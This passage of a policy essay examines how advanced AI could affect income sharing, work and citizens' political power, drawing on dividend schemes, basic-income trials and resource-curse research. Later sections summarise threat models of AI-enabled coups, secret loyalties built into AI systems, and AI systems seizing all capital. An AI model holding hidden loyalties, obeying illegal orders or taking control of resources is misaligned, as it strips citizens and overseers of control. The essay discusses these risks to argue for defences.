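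The harder problem is that a single payer could stop the payment. Workers used to get their 60 from thousands of employers, and any employer who stopped paying lost the work. Now two-thirds of their income comes from the government, which gets nothing in return. If it stopped paying, workers could withhold only about a tenth of output by striking. Politics would decide whether governments kept paying, but the form of the payment affects how easily they could stop.

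### Four ways to share the income

A government could pay everyone cash each year, give each person some capital, put capital into a public fund, or guarantee everyone some computing power.

| Arrangement | Who controls it | Can anyone revoke or sell it? | Does it carry a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cash transfer | The politicians who set the budget | Politicians can cut it every year; recipients have nothing to sell | No, only an income |
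| Individually owned capital | Each owner | A government would have to confiscate it or tax it away; owners can sell unless the law forbids it | Yes, if the shares have voting rights |
| Public wealth fund | A board that politicians usually appoint | Politicians can redirect the payout; individuals can't sell their part | The board votes, and citizens usually get only money or public services |
| Guaranteed computing | Whoever runs the data centres | The provider can restrict or end access; resale depends on the rules | No, and it provides a tool, not an income |

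Individually owned capital looks safest by Pettit's standard because stopping the income would mean taking people's property. But Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, warn that the policy would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate these holdings. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state firms, and many who needed money sold theirs cheaply. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also remove an option, since Ruth couldn't sell her holding to start her own school.

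In a public fund, a few people vote on everyone's behalf. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, puts Norway's oil fund at over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, but no citizen can withdraw their share.

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create such a fund from AI companies. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, leading AI firms would hand over half their stock, creating a fund worth about $7 trillion that would pay out 5% a year. Each of the roughly 340 million Americans would get just over $1,000 a year, far too little to live on.

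The bill would do more for collective agency than for income. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the fund's voting shares to block AI companies' decisions that they thought were bad for the country. Citizens would influence these votes only through the politicians who chose the commissioners. The commission is supposed to be bipartisan, but if it decided by majority, a president would need only four loyal commissioners to have enormous influence over the industry.

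Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested "universal basic compute", which Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry* describes as free access for people who can't afford expensive AI tools. Access to AI could help people do things that cash alone might not, such as contest an official decision. But the provider could limit what they did with it, as Anthropic did when it restricted Fable's use in AI development. If the guarantee were a fixed number of queries, it would soon be tiny compared with what everyone else was using, whereas a fixed percentage of the country's computing power would grow with the total.

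### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a share of the Permanent Fund's investment returns since 1982. The state puts part of its oil revenue into the fund, which is now worth $91.9 billion. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund's annual contribution makes up about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue.

The fund has lasted, but the size of the dividend depends on each year's politics. KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) reports that the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation. The governor proposed about $3,600 for 2026, which would have used up around half of the state's savings. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the legislature chose $1,000 again, plus $200 for energy costs. In White's *How to make the most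 of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (2026), a financial adviser recommends spending a third, saving a third and splurging the rest, which is sensible for a bonus but not for someone's whole income.

A $1,000 dividend for nearly 600,000 people costs about $600 million, less than a sixth of the $3.8 billion the fund sent to the state. Much of the rest benefits residents through public services, and some lawmakers opposed a larger dividend because they wanted the money for schools. But individual Alaskans have no right to a particular sum. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

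Her protection is her vote, which has worked to the extent that no government has abolished the dividend. We can reasonably expect a similar AI dividend to survive while elections work, but we have much less reason to expect its size to stay the same. A cut that is annoying when the dividend is a bonus would be frightening if the dividend were most of a household's income.

### Which taxes would still work after full automation?

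Alaska taxes oil because oil earns much of the income there. An AI dividend would likewise have to draw on whatever earned most of the income, and Growiec and his co-authors use a simple model to work out what that would be. In the model, production needs physical capital, such as chips, robots and factories, and thinking to direct that capital, which people or AI can do.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero once AI can do all the essential thinking. The share that goes to AI software also falls towards zero, because a firm can copy its software onto as much hardware as it can get. Hardware then becomes the scarce input, and its owners eventually receive almost all income.

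A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, could therefore raise useful revenue at first but would become less important over time. Revenue from taxes on chips, robots and other capital would keep up with the economy. Growiec and colleagues think a consumption tax would also help during the transition, but it could fail later if AI systems used large amounts of resources for something other than human consumption. The payment also has to grow to keep its share of output. If output doubled again to 400 and the payment stayed at 40, it would fall from a fifth of output to a tenth.

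Governments could also charge for capital before anyone builds it. AI Futures Project has proposed that governments cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to make them, and share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". In the model this works like a capital tax, but it is harder to evade because firms pay in advance.

In the extreme case, a government could tax away all the income from capital and divide it equally, or it could divide the capital itself equally, and everyone would receive the same income either way. But under the tax, a small group would still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues speculate that these owners would try to hide their capital, move it abroad, or lobby for payments that grew more slowly than the economy. They would have both the motive and the means to weaken the system that provided everyone else's income. This seems a strong reason to prefer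 shared ownership, although achieving it would mean overcoming the same owners' resistance.

### What if people no longer controlled the AI firms?

These policies assume that the income from AI belongs to people. Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems keep what they earn and reinvest it, perhaps because firms gave them that authority to stay competitive. If the AI systems respected human property, people would keep what they owned, but it would be a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose AI systems kept 80% of the 180 that went to capital in the earlier example. Human owners would receive only 36, so even taxing all of that income could not pay for a transfer of 40.

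Inequality among people might fall in this economy, because the human part would stagnate and hardly anyone in it could get rich from AI. Equal incomes are therefore a poor sign that people still have agency. The same calculation applies to the more ordinary case of a country whose AI and data centres belong to foreigners, since its government may be unable to tax most of the gains.

In the worst case, AI systems ignore human property rights and take over all the capital. They could then set people's incomes at any level, including zero, so individually owned shares would be no safer than an annual transfer. The paper's policy analysis assumes this doesn't happen, so its recommendations are for a world where people have already solved the problem of controlling AI.

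### Does it matter whether people choose to stop working?

Even an income that nobody could stop would replace only part of what people get from a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review from Google DeepMind (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), compares several groups of people who don't work or don't need to.

A study of plant closures in Denmark found that workers had a 79% higher risk of death in the year they lost their jobs, and still had an 11% higher risk twenty years later, despite the country's generous welfare system. Unemployed people are also much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but their day-to-day mood is often about the same, apparently because they swap unpleasant hours at work for leisure.

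Retired people don't work either, yet in large American surveys over 90% of them are satisfied with their lives. One study followed people through retirement and found that about 70% changed little, 25% got worse and then recovered, and 5% improved. It included only people who survived for about eight years, so it may have missed some of the worst outcomes. The 20–30% of retirees who say they had no choice about retiring do much worse than the rest, in ways that resemble the effects of unemployment.

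The pattern is similar for mothers. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared even worse than those who worked out of financial need and would rather have been at home, and worst of all the mothers studied. Most people also keep working when they can afford to stop. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working, even though the average prize in one American study was worth $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours.

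Chan and colleagues conclude that wellbeing depends more on whether people chose their situation than on whether they work. This is probably right, but it is hard to separate the effect of lacking a choice from the effects of whatever took the choice away. Someone who retires because of illness or a layoff has other reasons to be unhappy, and adjusting for health and income may not account for all of them.

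A European study found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed the early retirement age, although their benefits and social activities hardly changed. This is also hard to explain by choice, because they had not found a job or made any new decision. The most likely explanation is that other people stopped expecting them to work, and perhaps they stopped expecting it of themselves.

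The review also describes people who are content but dependent, such as citizens of the Gulf states, who could long count on comfortable government jobs. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees. After oil prices collapsed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to objections with more repression. Surveys of wellbeing taken before the collapse would have shown little of how weak these citizens' position was.

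Dependence within a family carries a similar risk. Women with jobs find it easier to leave unhappy marriages. Among people who divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men.

### What people did with unconditional cash

Chan and colleagues leave out trials of basic income, a regular payment with no conditions. Two large recent trials each lasted three years. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) studied Germans aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on below-average incomes. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied low-income Americans in the same age range.

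| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | €1,200 | $1,000 |
| Recipients and comparison group | 107 and 1,580 | 1,000 and 2,000 (who got $50 a month) |
| Work | No detectable change in employment | Participation in work 3.9 points lower; 1–2 fewer hours a week |
| Time | 1.3 more hours a week with friends | Mainly more leisure |
| Wellbeing | Life satisfaction up 0.43 standard deviations | Higher in the first year, then no different |

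An improvement of 0.43 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to above about two-thirds of it. The German recipients' sense of autonomy was also 0.32 standard deviations higher. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the recipients kept their jobs. WU Vienna, a university whose researchers took part, says that both the public and academic experts had expected a much larger effect on work.

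On average, 91% of the improvement in wellbeing remained in surveys six and eighteen months after the payments ended. Savings may be part of the reason. Recipients saved about €455 a month more than the comparison group, so over three years they built up roughly €16,000 more in savings of their own.

The American results are less encouraging. Vivalt and colleagues found that households earned about 29 cents less for each dollar they received. Recipients spent longer between jobs but didn't end up in better ones. OpenResearch, which ran the study, reports in *Key Findings* that recipients still came to see work as more important, and interprets their shorter hours as a sign that they had more freedom to choose jobs that suited them. That may be true of some, but it is a generous interpretation of the average result, since job quality didn't improve.

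Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German payments did more for wellbeing because each recipient controlled all of the money. The American households had three members on average, so the payment often had to cover several people's needs. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance. These explanations are plausible, but the trials differed in too many ways to test them. The German trial was also small and relied on people's own reports, and a charity that gives away basic incomes funded it.

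Neither trial shows what happens when there are few jobs to return to. About 94% of the German participants were working for pay when the study began, so the money added to their wages. They all knew it would stop after three years, which was a good reason not to quit. During that time, no official could reduce it or demand anything beyond answers to a few surveys. The gain in autonomy is therefore good evidence that a guaranteed payment makes people freer, but weak evidence that a payment politicians reset every year would do the same.

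### Status and purpose without a job

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job provides five things besides money: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others. A cash transfer directly replaces only the money. An Australian study of unemployed people found that financial strain best predicted their wellbeing, but that status, structure and shared purpose also mattered.

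People without jobs already find some of what work provides besides income elsewhere. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied, and in some studies the benefits appear at one hour a week and grow little beyond two. Hobbies seem to help too, especially active ones. Looking after grandchildren now and then is good for most grandparents, but being their main carer is often a strain. But studies in several countries find that retiring early weakens memory and other mental abilities, and these activities may only partly offset that decline.

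More money and time don't automatically lead people to take up such activities. The German recipients volunteered for 1.3 hours a week and the comparison group for 0.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The American recipients spent no more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills. They were free to prefer leisure, but these results give reason to doubt that a basic income would lead large numbers of people to volunteer or make art.

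A government could instead offer everyone a job. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Depression, lengthened participants' lives by about a year. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a policy brief on basic income and a job guarantee tried in the Austrian town of Marienthal, treats individual autonomy as central when comparing such schemes. By that standard, a guaranteed job is much better when people can turn it down and still afford to live. But the brief discusses both policies as ways to repair existing safety nets, not as replacements for an economy's ordinary jobs.

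Judging a future without work by the experience of retirees makes it look too good, because most retirees have had careers and other people think they have earned their rest. A 40-year-old whose occupation has disappeared does not have that standing, and in a recent American poll, 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The stigma might fade if hardly anyone worked. A British study found that unemployment hurt people less when their partners or many others in their region were also out of work. But this effect would help little during a long transition in which most people still had jobs.

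Volunteering also does people more good when they feel that others appreciate it. Someone who drives a neighbour to hospital today knows that the neighbour might otherwise miss the appointment. Bostrom has asked what would be left of such purposes if machines could do everything better. These studies of retirees, lottery winners and volunteers can't settle his question, because everyone in them lives in a society that still needs human help.

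## Could citizens keep political power if the state no longer needed them?

Alaskans have kept their dividend because politicians need their votes. But a vote has an effect only if officials count it honestly and the loser leaves office. Rulers who want to ignore the result have rarely been able to do so alone, because they need people to pay taxes, work, fight and carry out orders. If AI could do all this for them, citizens might still vote but have no way to make a government respect the result.

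### Four things rulers need from people

Charles I of England ruled for eleven years without a parliament, but in 1640 he had to call one because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Its members used the chance to limit his powers. A government that could fund itself with taxes from a few AI companies would rarely have to ask ordinary people for money.

Workers can put pressure on a government by going on strike. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah. His government lost much of its income, and he fled the country in January 1979. Even a state funded by oil depended on the people who pumped it. AI and robots could replace those workers, along with workers at the ports and power stations where strikes do the most damage.

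A ruler may also need soldiers who will act against their fellow citizens. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag members out, and within hours 190 members had met and voted unanimously to end martial law. Autonomous drones would have carried out those orders unless someone had designed them not to.

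Officials can refuse too. In December 2016 the head of Gambia's electoral commission announced that Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled for 22 years, had lost the presidential election. Jammeh left only after neighbouring countries sent troops, but they had a reason to send them because an official had published the true result. An AI that compiled the results might publish whatever figures the president's office gave it.

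These kinds of dependence may not all end at the same time. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to replace office workers before robots replace manual workers. A government might then need very few clerks but still need electricians and dockers. Those workers would keep some bargaining power, but they would be a small group whose loyalty a ruler could afford to buy.

### Did armies and strikes win people the vote?

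New weapons have shifted power between rulers and people before. Drago and Laine describe how bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and this elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and as massed infantry replaced chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell. The evidence from so long ago is thin, but the reasoning is plausible. It suggests that drones could concentrate power again if a few people could command huge numbers of them.

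The history of the vote is better evidence. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected a proposal to give all men the vote. Workers began a general strike, parliament gave way within about a week, and the electorate grew roughly tenfold. But richer and better-educated men had extra votes, and another general strike in 1902 failed to end this. Parliament abolished the extra votes in 1919, after the First World War, and also gave the vote to some women, including the widows of soldiers killed in it. Most women could not vote in national elections until 1948.

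The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. An elite could promise the poor more money instead, but the poor would have little reason to believe a promise that the elite could easily break once the crowds had gone home. The vote is harder to take back, so it gives the poor influence that lasts after the unrest ends. The political scientist Adam Przeworski compared suffrage reforms across the world in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009). He also found that poorer people gained the vote when they posed a threat of revolution, whereas women gained it mainly when parties expected to benefit from their support.

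Being needed by the state has not always been enough to secure the vote. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet much of the South kept them from voting until 1965. People have also kept the vote after the need that helped them win it had passed. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting men for Vietnam who were too young to vote. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds can still vote. But the government continued to need their work and taxes, so this is weak evidence that rights would survive if the government needed nothing from them.

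### The intelligence curse

Like Kulveit and his co-authors, Drago and Laine expect governments to neglect people they no longer need. A state that taxes engineers has a reason to build the schools that train them. If AI does the engineering, the schools no longer pay for themselves. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that this may well be true, but that nobody powerful will have an incentive to fund the schools.

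This has been called the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, but about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Drago and Laine think AI could be worse for citizens than oil. An oil state still needs soldiers, officials and people to run the wells, as the Shah discovered, but AI and robots could replace those people too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them. Rulers who relied on AI would have less reason to do so, because AI keeps improving.

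Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when government revenue, which anyone can check, looks more like that of Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% from oil, or Congo, which gets about a third from mining. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. But Drago and Laine also list Norway, at about 30%, and Norwegians are among the freest people in the world, so a government's sources of income can't show by themselves whether its citizens are losing power.

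### Does oil make countries less democratic?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested the claim on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points. Minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This supports the comparison with AI, because oil wells and mines bring the state a lot of money and employ few people, while farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly.

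Ross also found that governments were more democratic when they raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales. But his measure combines taxes on workers with taxes on companies, and the intelligence curse is about a shift from taxing workers to taxing companies. Some specialists doubt that taxes lead to democracy. Ross quotes one who argues that heavy taxes in the Middle East have caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

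In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no resource curse when they used data from 1800 to 2006 to track how each country changed as its resource income changed. This method avoids blaming oil for differences that existed before its discovery. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before it found oil. Haber and Menaldo's criticism somewhat weakens Ross's study, because his estimate for oil was no longer statistically significant when he ran a similar test.

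In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

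Oil seems to have harmed democracy mainly after the money started going straight to governments. If AI companies kept most of their profits, governments would have less of this kind of income, but the companies might become rich enough to dominate the governments. The oil studies provide little evidence about that danger.

Citizens have gained some power when oil production declined. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some would have become more democratic anyway, but after 15 years their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among these producers. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy grew and elections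 became more competitive. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. Citizens of a state funded by AI could not expect even these limited gains, because its income would not run out.

### Norway and Oman

Oil has harmed democracy much less in countries that were already rich or democratic. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by almost a full point if its income is $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if its income is $8,000. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, examined 12 countries after their oil discoveries peaked, comparing each with a weighted average of similar countries that had no such peak. Most became less democratic than the comparison, but India and Colombia, which had been highly democratic, did not. Smith and Waldner,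 in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela.

Norway is the best-known success. The state taxes oil companies' additional profits at up to 78%, and it owns shares in many oil and gas fields and 67% of the energy company Equinor, according to Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues*. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) put the state's income from oil and gas at 686 billion kroner for the year, or about 120,000 kroner per inhabitant. Thorsson (2026), in *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026*, reports that when the Iran war raised energy prices, the government said the windfall should go into the country's wealth fund.

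Norway had good institutions before it had oil. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, little corruption and an attentive press. The Norwegian state has also always needed its citizens. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from people's work and spending, and the army still relies on conscripts. Norway shows that a democracy can handle an enormous unearned income while it still needs its citizens, but there is no example yet of a democracy doing so after it stopped needing them.

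Few countries start from such a strong position, and democracy has declined even while rulers still needed their people. Figures in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) imply that 28% of the world's people lived in democracies in 2024, down from 52% in 2016. Much of that fall comes from the judgment that India no longer qualified as a democracy, but 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and only 19 more democratic.

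Some autocrats share their oil money generously. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states provide welfare when they fear being overthrown, as Oman's rulers did during the 1960s and 1970s. The welfare improved Omanis' lives but did not give them control over their government. Drago and Laine doubt that the same pressure would work on a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot organised opposition early and use drones against an uprising.

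The comparison with oil is therefore a good reason to worry about people in autocracies and weak democracies. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen in a country like Norway, where the outcome would depend on whether strong institutions can survive without the bargaining power that helped create them.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Citizens could also lose power suddenly. Tom Davidson doubts that people would gradually lose control and is more worried about coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would let a small group seize power without the many helpers that past coups needed.

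Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests three ways citizens could lose political power. A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI that is loyal to him personally rather than to the institutions it is supposed to serve. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that a government then buys unknowingly and discovers too late. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

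Each person who might refuse to carry out an illegal order makes it riskier to attempt. As an invented example, suppose an order succeeds only if 20 officials all carry it out, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real officials influence one another, so the true numbers could be quite different.

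Davidson and his co-authors want strong rules on how people may use AI, including requirements that it follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Developers would test for hidden loyalties and restrict access to their models so that even senior executives could not use them freely. Armed forces would buy AI from several companies, and more than one branch of government would oversee it. Companies would have to disclose enough for outsiders to notice a growing danger.

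Buying models from several companies helps because copies of the same model tend to make the same decisions. If one model held all 20 posts and had a 10% chance of obeying an illegal order, there would be roughly a 10% chance that every copy obeyed. If an unrelated model with the same failure rate also had to agree to the order, the chance would fall to 1%. That advantage would disappear if the same trick fooled both models.

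AI that refuses unlawful orders would be a good defence against a coup that breaks the law, but it would protect much less against a ruler who controls the legislature and can change the law first. In an established autocracy, AI that follows the law might enforce censorship more reliably than any police officer.

### What could citizens use to keep power?

Forethought suggests giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers, which could tell them how to keep power widely shared. An adviser could explain to Ruth why the city refused her a different flat and draft a perfect appeal. She would understand her situation better, but the city could still ignore her. Advisers would be much more useful while governments still depend on people, because they could then help millions of citizens agree on a demand and organise a strike for it.

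A government might block this use, so it matters who runs the adviser. A model on people's own computers is harder to withdraw than an online service, though it would probably be weaker than the government's. People could also leave too much to an adviser. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that taking part in politics is valuable in itself, partly because people learn what they want by doing it. Someone whose adviser followed every debate and cast her vote might get good results for years without developing political views of her own.

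AI can help people deliberate too. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They asked small groups in Britain for their opinions on divisive political questions. An AI drafted a statement from these opinions that the group might support, then revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. The research, which involved 5,734 people, suggests that AI could make careful discussion practical on a large scale. But the AI's lead over the mediators was modest, and nobody had to act on what the groups agreed.

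In 2015, Taiwan's government used a similar process to consult the public about Uber. The software, Polis, finds statements that opposing camps agree on, and the government later wrote some of the results into its rules. But it could have ignored them, since AI-supported deliberation can improve collective decisions without obliging a government to carry them out.

Laws that reserve certain posts for people are more promising, at least for judges, military commanders and the officials who count votes. In the example of the illegal order, keeping people in 10 of the 20 posts would limit the order's chance of success to about 35%. The wording of such a law matters because it would fail if the ruler could send the order through a different office, or dismiss anyone who refused and immediately appoint a loyal replacement.

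Constitutions can limit how long anyone holds new powers. Forethought proposes that major laws and institutions created during the transition to advanced AI should expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the United States in the project. Permanent agreements replaced them about nine years later.

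Expiry dates are a good check on a government's emergency powers or its control of military AI, but they could be disastrous for citizens' own protections, which it would be safer to make permanent. If the right to a human judge lapsed after 20 years, people would have to win it again, perhaps when they had much less to bargain with.

People can consult AI advisers and hold AI-supported discussions without a new law, as long as they have access to good models. The other protections require legislation and a government that will obey it. Citizens can demand these now because governments still need their taxes, work and military service. As Acemoglu and Robinson argue about the vote, people with temporary bargaining power should use it to get something that will outlast it. A promise to act later would give them little protection. Acting early also risks passing bad laws, and Forethought warns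 that many of its own proposals may turn out to be misguided. Legislators should therefore leave room to correct the technical details, such as how to test an AI for hidden loyalties.

### The American midterms of November 2026

American voters had a chance to use this power in the 2026 midterms, when AI was a newly prominent issue and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). A year earlier, fewer than one American in a hundred had named technology as the country's most important problem.

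Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour stronger safety rules did well. This is some evidence that AI companies can't yet buy the election results they want. But AI as an issue did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and campaign groups can look successful by supporting candidates who would have won anyway.

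Campaigns adopted AI quickly in the same elections. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. Some ads only used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) reports that more than 70% of the 220 AI-made videos researchers had found by 11 October did not disclose that they used AI. Voters have a harder time understanding their options when they can't tell whether a candidate really said something.

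The ads don't seem to have determined who won. Groups affiliated with the Republicans paid for about 90% of them, and the Republicans lost by wide margins. They might have lost by more without the ads, so this is weak evidence. But it fits Lazar and Cuéllar's view that changing people's votes is very difficult and that fake content had mattered little to democracies up to 2025. Lazar and Cuéllar also expect any advantage from a new campaign tool to be short-lived, because the other side can adopt it before the next election.

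For now, American citizens can make politicians pay attention to AI. Whether they will get binding protections is less certain. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

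## Which futures keep people in charge by limiting AI or spreading control of it?

Citizens would more easily keep any protections they win now if organisations still needed people, or if no single government or company controlled the best AI. Several proposed futures rely on one of these conditions. They differ mainly in whether AI's influence stays limited on its own or someone has to limit it.

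### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can stay in charge without drastic new laws or a technical breakthrough. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades.

Their main reason is that better AI models are only the first of four stages. Companies have to turn the models into products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations have to rearrange their work, which takes longest. Factory owners who swapped steam engines for electric power gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power station, once owners had laid out factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

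Narayanan applies the same reasoning to software in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He estimates that writing code was about a third of the work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and answering for it. Suppose a project takes 30 days, 10 of them spent coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 21 days, and even instant coding would cut it to just 20.

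Organisations move even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

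Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods engineers already use for other risky systems, rather than have a person approve every decision. They expect that person either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a competitor who skips the check. Under their approach, the housing AI in Ruth's city might be allowed to recommend flats but not to evict anyone. It would stop automatically if it began rejecting far more applicants than usual, officers would audit a sample of its work, and the department could reverse any allocation within a month. Officers would spend more of their time telling the AI what to do and supervising it. Narayanan compares such workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

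This future does fairly well on reversibility, because slow change gives regulators time to act. When California withdrew the permit of Cruise, a self-driving car company, Cruise fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies that control their AI badly will usually fall behind in the market like this, but they admit that this didn't happen with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product. If a housing AI quietly treats some tenants unfairly, that harm also seems harder to trace than a car crash.

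"AI as Normal Technology" is weakest on whether most people would keep their agency. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power among the risks of normal AI. People who control AI the way an operator controls a crane would keep some agency, but the paper doesn't show that most people would have such a job. It also leaves out military AI, although needing fewer soldiers is one of the main ways a government could stop depending on its citizens.

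### Does AI's progress in 2026 refute the argument?

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new breakthrough is no reason to doubt their forecast. Narayanan adds that AI agents have become much more capable over about two years but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. Most tests give the same score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A firm can safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but the second is nearly useless without supervision.

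Some of his claims about AI's capabilities have not held up well, though. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. That November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. It adds that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond subjects like maths and coding.

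Alpöge directed Claude much as Narayanan's crane operator directs a crane. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026), he chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem. But Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he could not fully explain the parts Claude had worked out. Mathematicians can accept this for a while because software checks each step, but no such software exists to check housing policy. An officer who understood the AI's plan as poorly as Alpöge understood parts of his proof would have very little control over it.

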